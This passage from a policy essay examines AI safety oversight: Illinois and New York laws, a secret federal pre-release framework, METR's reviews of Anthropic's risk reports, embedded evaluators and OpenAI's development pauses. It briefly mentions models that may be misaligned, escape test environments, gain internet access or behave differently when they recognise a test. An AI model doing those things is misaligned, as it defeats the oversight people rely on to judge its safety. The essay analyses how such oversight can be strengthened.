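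The power to act is weaker. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the attorney general can enforce each of the three laws, so people who are harmed can't sue under them. The Illinois law doesn't let anyone block the release of a model for being too dangerous. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before operating in the state, but it covers matters such as their owners, addresses and contacts.

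New York and Illinois limit the fine for a first violation to $1 million, and Illinois allows up to $3 million for later ones. The Illinois audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even for the smallest, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so these developers may worry more about bad publicity.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois auditor will check whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. The audit won't test whether each model is safe. The company has to describe how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, but it sets the thresholds itself. If it promises to act only on extreme dangers, an auditor could find that it kept its promise even though its model is quite dangerous.

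The law can also punish a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, has accused it of writing a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and contains nothing binding about how the company uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI also has two documents. It published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements, and said that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). A sensible regulator would want to know which of a company's promises the auditor will cover.

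The laws cover very few of the harms that worry people. In Illinois, a "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These rules don't help a job applicant rejected by a biased program.

MultiState points out that the 2028 start date gives auditors about a year and a half to develop expertise. They will need it because a company can publish an audit that reveals very little, as New York City's bias audits have shown.

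### A federal check with secret terms

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

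This order gives the government no formal power to block a release. Just Security explains that the order creates no licensing requirement, and that the president couldn't have created one without authority from a statute. But the government can pressure companies in other ways. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes from such events that the country now has a licensing system in practice.

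An official who can remove a model from the market has far more power than an Illinois auditor, and people have less reason to trust how officials use it if they can't see the rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was protecting the public or punishing a company it disliked. In procedural justice terms, the government had no way to show that it was neutral.

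Some secrecy is reasonable. If officials published their exact test questions, companies could train their models to pass, and the questions might give criminals ideas. But the government could still publish what triggers a review, who decides and how a company can object.

The trigger needs careful design too. Regulators often use the amount of computing power that went into training, because they can measure it in advance. Tech Policy Press argues that computing power should only be a first screen, since a company can stay just below the threshold or use cheap extra training to give a model new abilities. Any trigger for American companies would also leave a gap. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework leaves out open models, which anybody can download, and wasn't designed for Chinese developers.

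### An outside review of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports. Its October 2026 review illustrates what an outsider can find out and what remains hidden.

The review concerned Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), particularly its section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In several of its eight main claims, Anthropic argued that the models probably aren't good enough at causing serious harm in secret, that severe misalignment nobody has noticed is unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if something went wrong.

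In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

It matters whether an outside reviewer agrees with a company's reasons as well as its conclusion. Suppose a zoo says that visitors are safe because its lion is tame, its fence is strong and the lion is only a cub. An inspector who agrees only because the lion is a cub is warning the zoo that visitors may not be safe next year, when the lion is bigger.

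Anthropic engaged METR for the review, and the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. After hearing the company's comments, METR made only minor changes that did not alter its conclusions.

The public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that METR could read. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the public version might have been too optimistic.

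A non-expert can't judge Anthropic's eight claims, but she can learn from METR's review that a group with more information than the public agreed with the rating, though it found the evidence weak. The review also shows that the main reason for reassurance will disappear as the models improve. It doesn't show whether the internal report was accurate, because METR collected no evidence of its own.

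### Vetoes and redactions

A company's right to veto reviews affects how people should read every review of it, even if the company never uses the veto. Suppose reviewers write ten reports, five of them damning, and companies veto four of the damning ones. The public would see six reports, only one of them damning, and would think serious problems were much rarer than they are. The publication of METR's critical review is a good sign, but outsiders can't count the reviews that go unpublished.

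Anthropic has since given up this right. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

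Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures help readers see how much they are taking on trust, though they still have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

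In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. People don't need technical knowledge to understand that a company may have crossed a threshold it set for itself.

Ajeya Cotra of METR would like evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are currently too vague to verify or disprove, so outsiders should put more effort into producing evidence. If evaluators publish it, other scientists can form their own views and notice when a company has hired a friendly evaluator. Most people wouldn't read the evidence, but they would benefit because scientists with nothing to gain from faster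 AI development would.

### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that if METR were held to the independence rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic because of conflicts of interest.

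METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with AI companies had affected its process and some of its judgement calls. The companies also give METR access to their models and let it use them for free. The alternative may be worse, since an evaluator can't find out much if the companies refuse to let it in. A law requiring companies to let evaluators in would make good relations less important.

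METR's published criticism is evidence that it doesn't simply tell Anthropic what the company wants to hear. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected the company to revise the report, and published its original review along with an updated one so that readers could compare them. This suggests that an evaluator can influence a company through publicity alone. But the episode doesn't answer the objection about authority, because Anthropic could have ignored the criticism.

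Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators may have similar access, but they have less power, because an AI company can end their placement while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

Funding is another problem, because Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment gives some support for that view.

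### When a company stops itself

A company can also make its claims more believable by giving up something valuable, such as development time. OpenAI paused some of its AI development for two weeks in August 2026, after it decided that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing at that point. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

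Stopping work costs money, so a pause is better evidence of good intentions than a promise. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold for its pause, decided that Astra had crossed it and chose when to resume. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI was more careful than Anthropic or had a more dangerous model. An evaluator with good access to both companies could have helped.

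A company can also change its commitments when they become inconvenient. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was low enough. Amodei defended this change too as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that a fixed promise can turn out badly, but the public can't rely much on a promise that the company can rewrite.

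OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a company might argue that its staff can safely use a model because the model can't reach the internet. An expert can then test whether that is true. This makes a safety case much easier to criticise than a general statement that the company takes safety seriously, but only if somebody outside the company can read it.

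On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements, especially because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. However, he considers them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Putting the evidence in plain words

Hardly anyone will read a safety case or a 186-page risk report. A company or regulator can still give people a short summary that answers three questions. The statements in this table are invented:

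| Question | Hard to judge | Easier to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked? | "The model underwent rigorous external evaluation." | "A university laboratory tested the model for three weeks. We paid for the tests but couldn't change or block the report." |
| What would have stopped the release? | "The remaining risk was acceptable." | "We would have cancelled the release if the model had escaped from its test environment even once. It didn't escape in 200 attempts." |
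| Who answers for failure? | "Safety is our highest priority." | "Our chief safety officer approved the release. The attorney general can fine us if we have misled you." |

A plain statement can still mislead. No escapes in 200 attempts sounds like proof that the model can't escape, but a model that escaped 1.5% of the time would have a reasonable chance of passing:

$$(1 - 0.015)^{200} \approx 0.05$$

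That is a chance of about one in twenty, if each attempt is independent. A better summary would add that the tests could easily miss a problem that occurs less than once in 100 attempts, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists the second problem among the limitations of its report, and running more attempts would not fix it.

Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that makes an honest mistake might therefore pay nothing under this provision, though other laws may still make it liable for any resulting harm.

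A short summary of METR's October review could read: "Anthropic asked METR to review its safety report. METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it thought the company's evidence was weak. METR ran no tests for this review and couldn't have stopped a release." This summary might make readers feel safer about today's models and less safe about next year's, which is roughly what METR's findings justify.

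### How good is the evidence for these recommendations?

Some of the advice rests on experiments, though mostly from other settings, and some is only inference:

| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Have a neutral body choose and pay auditors | A field experiment on pollution audits. Applying it to AI is inference. |
| Explain openly how the technology works | The Singapore experiment with invented AI companies. |
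| Name an outside body that checked the system | Mixed experimental results. Labels raised trust in one study, but a certificate for an AI investment adviser did not. |
| Say who answers for failure | Answers in the 47-country survey, which are weaker evidence than an experiment. |
| Say what would have stopped the release | Inference from research on neutrality, since a rule set in advance is harder to bend. |
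| Describe what the company redacted | Inference from METR's reviews. |
| Give a regulator the power to stop a release | Inference, along with polls that show support for independent standards and for government power to block risky systems. |

The experiments on trust measured only what people believed, while Duflo and colleagues tested whether auditors told the truth and factories polluted less. A government that can fund only one reform should probably change how companies choose and pay their auditors, because a clear summary of an unreliable audit would only spread its mistakes.
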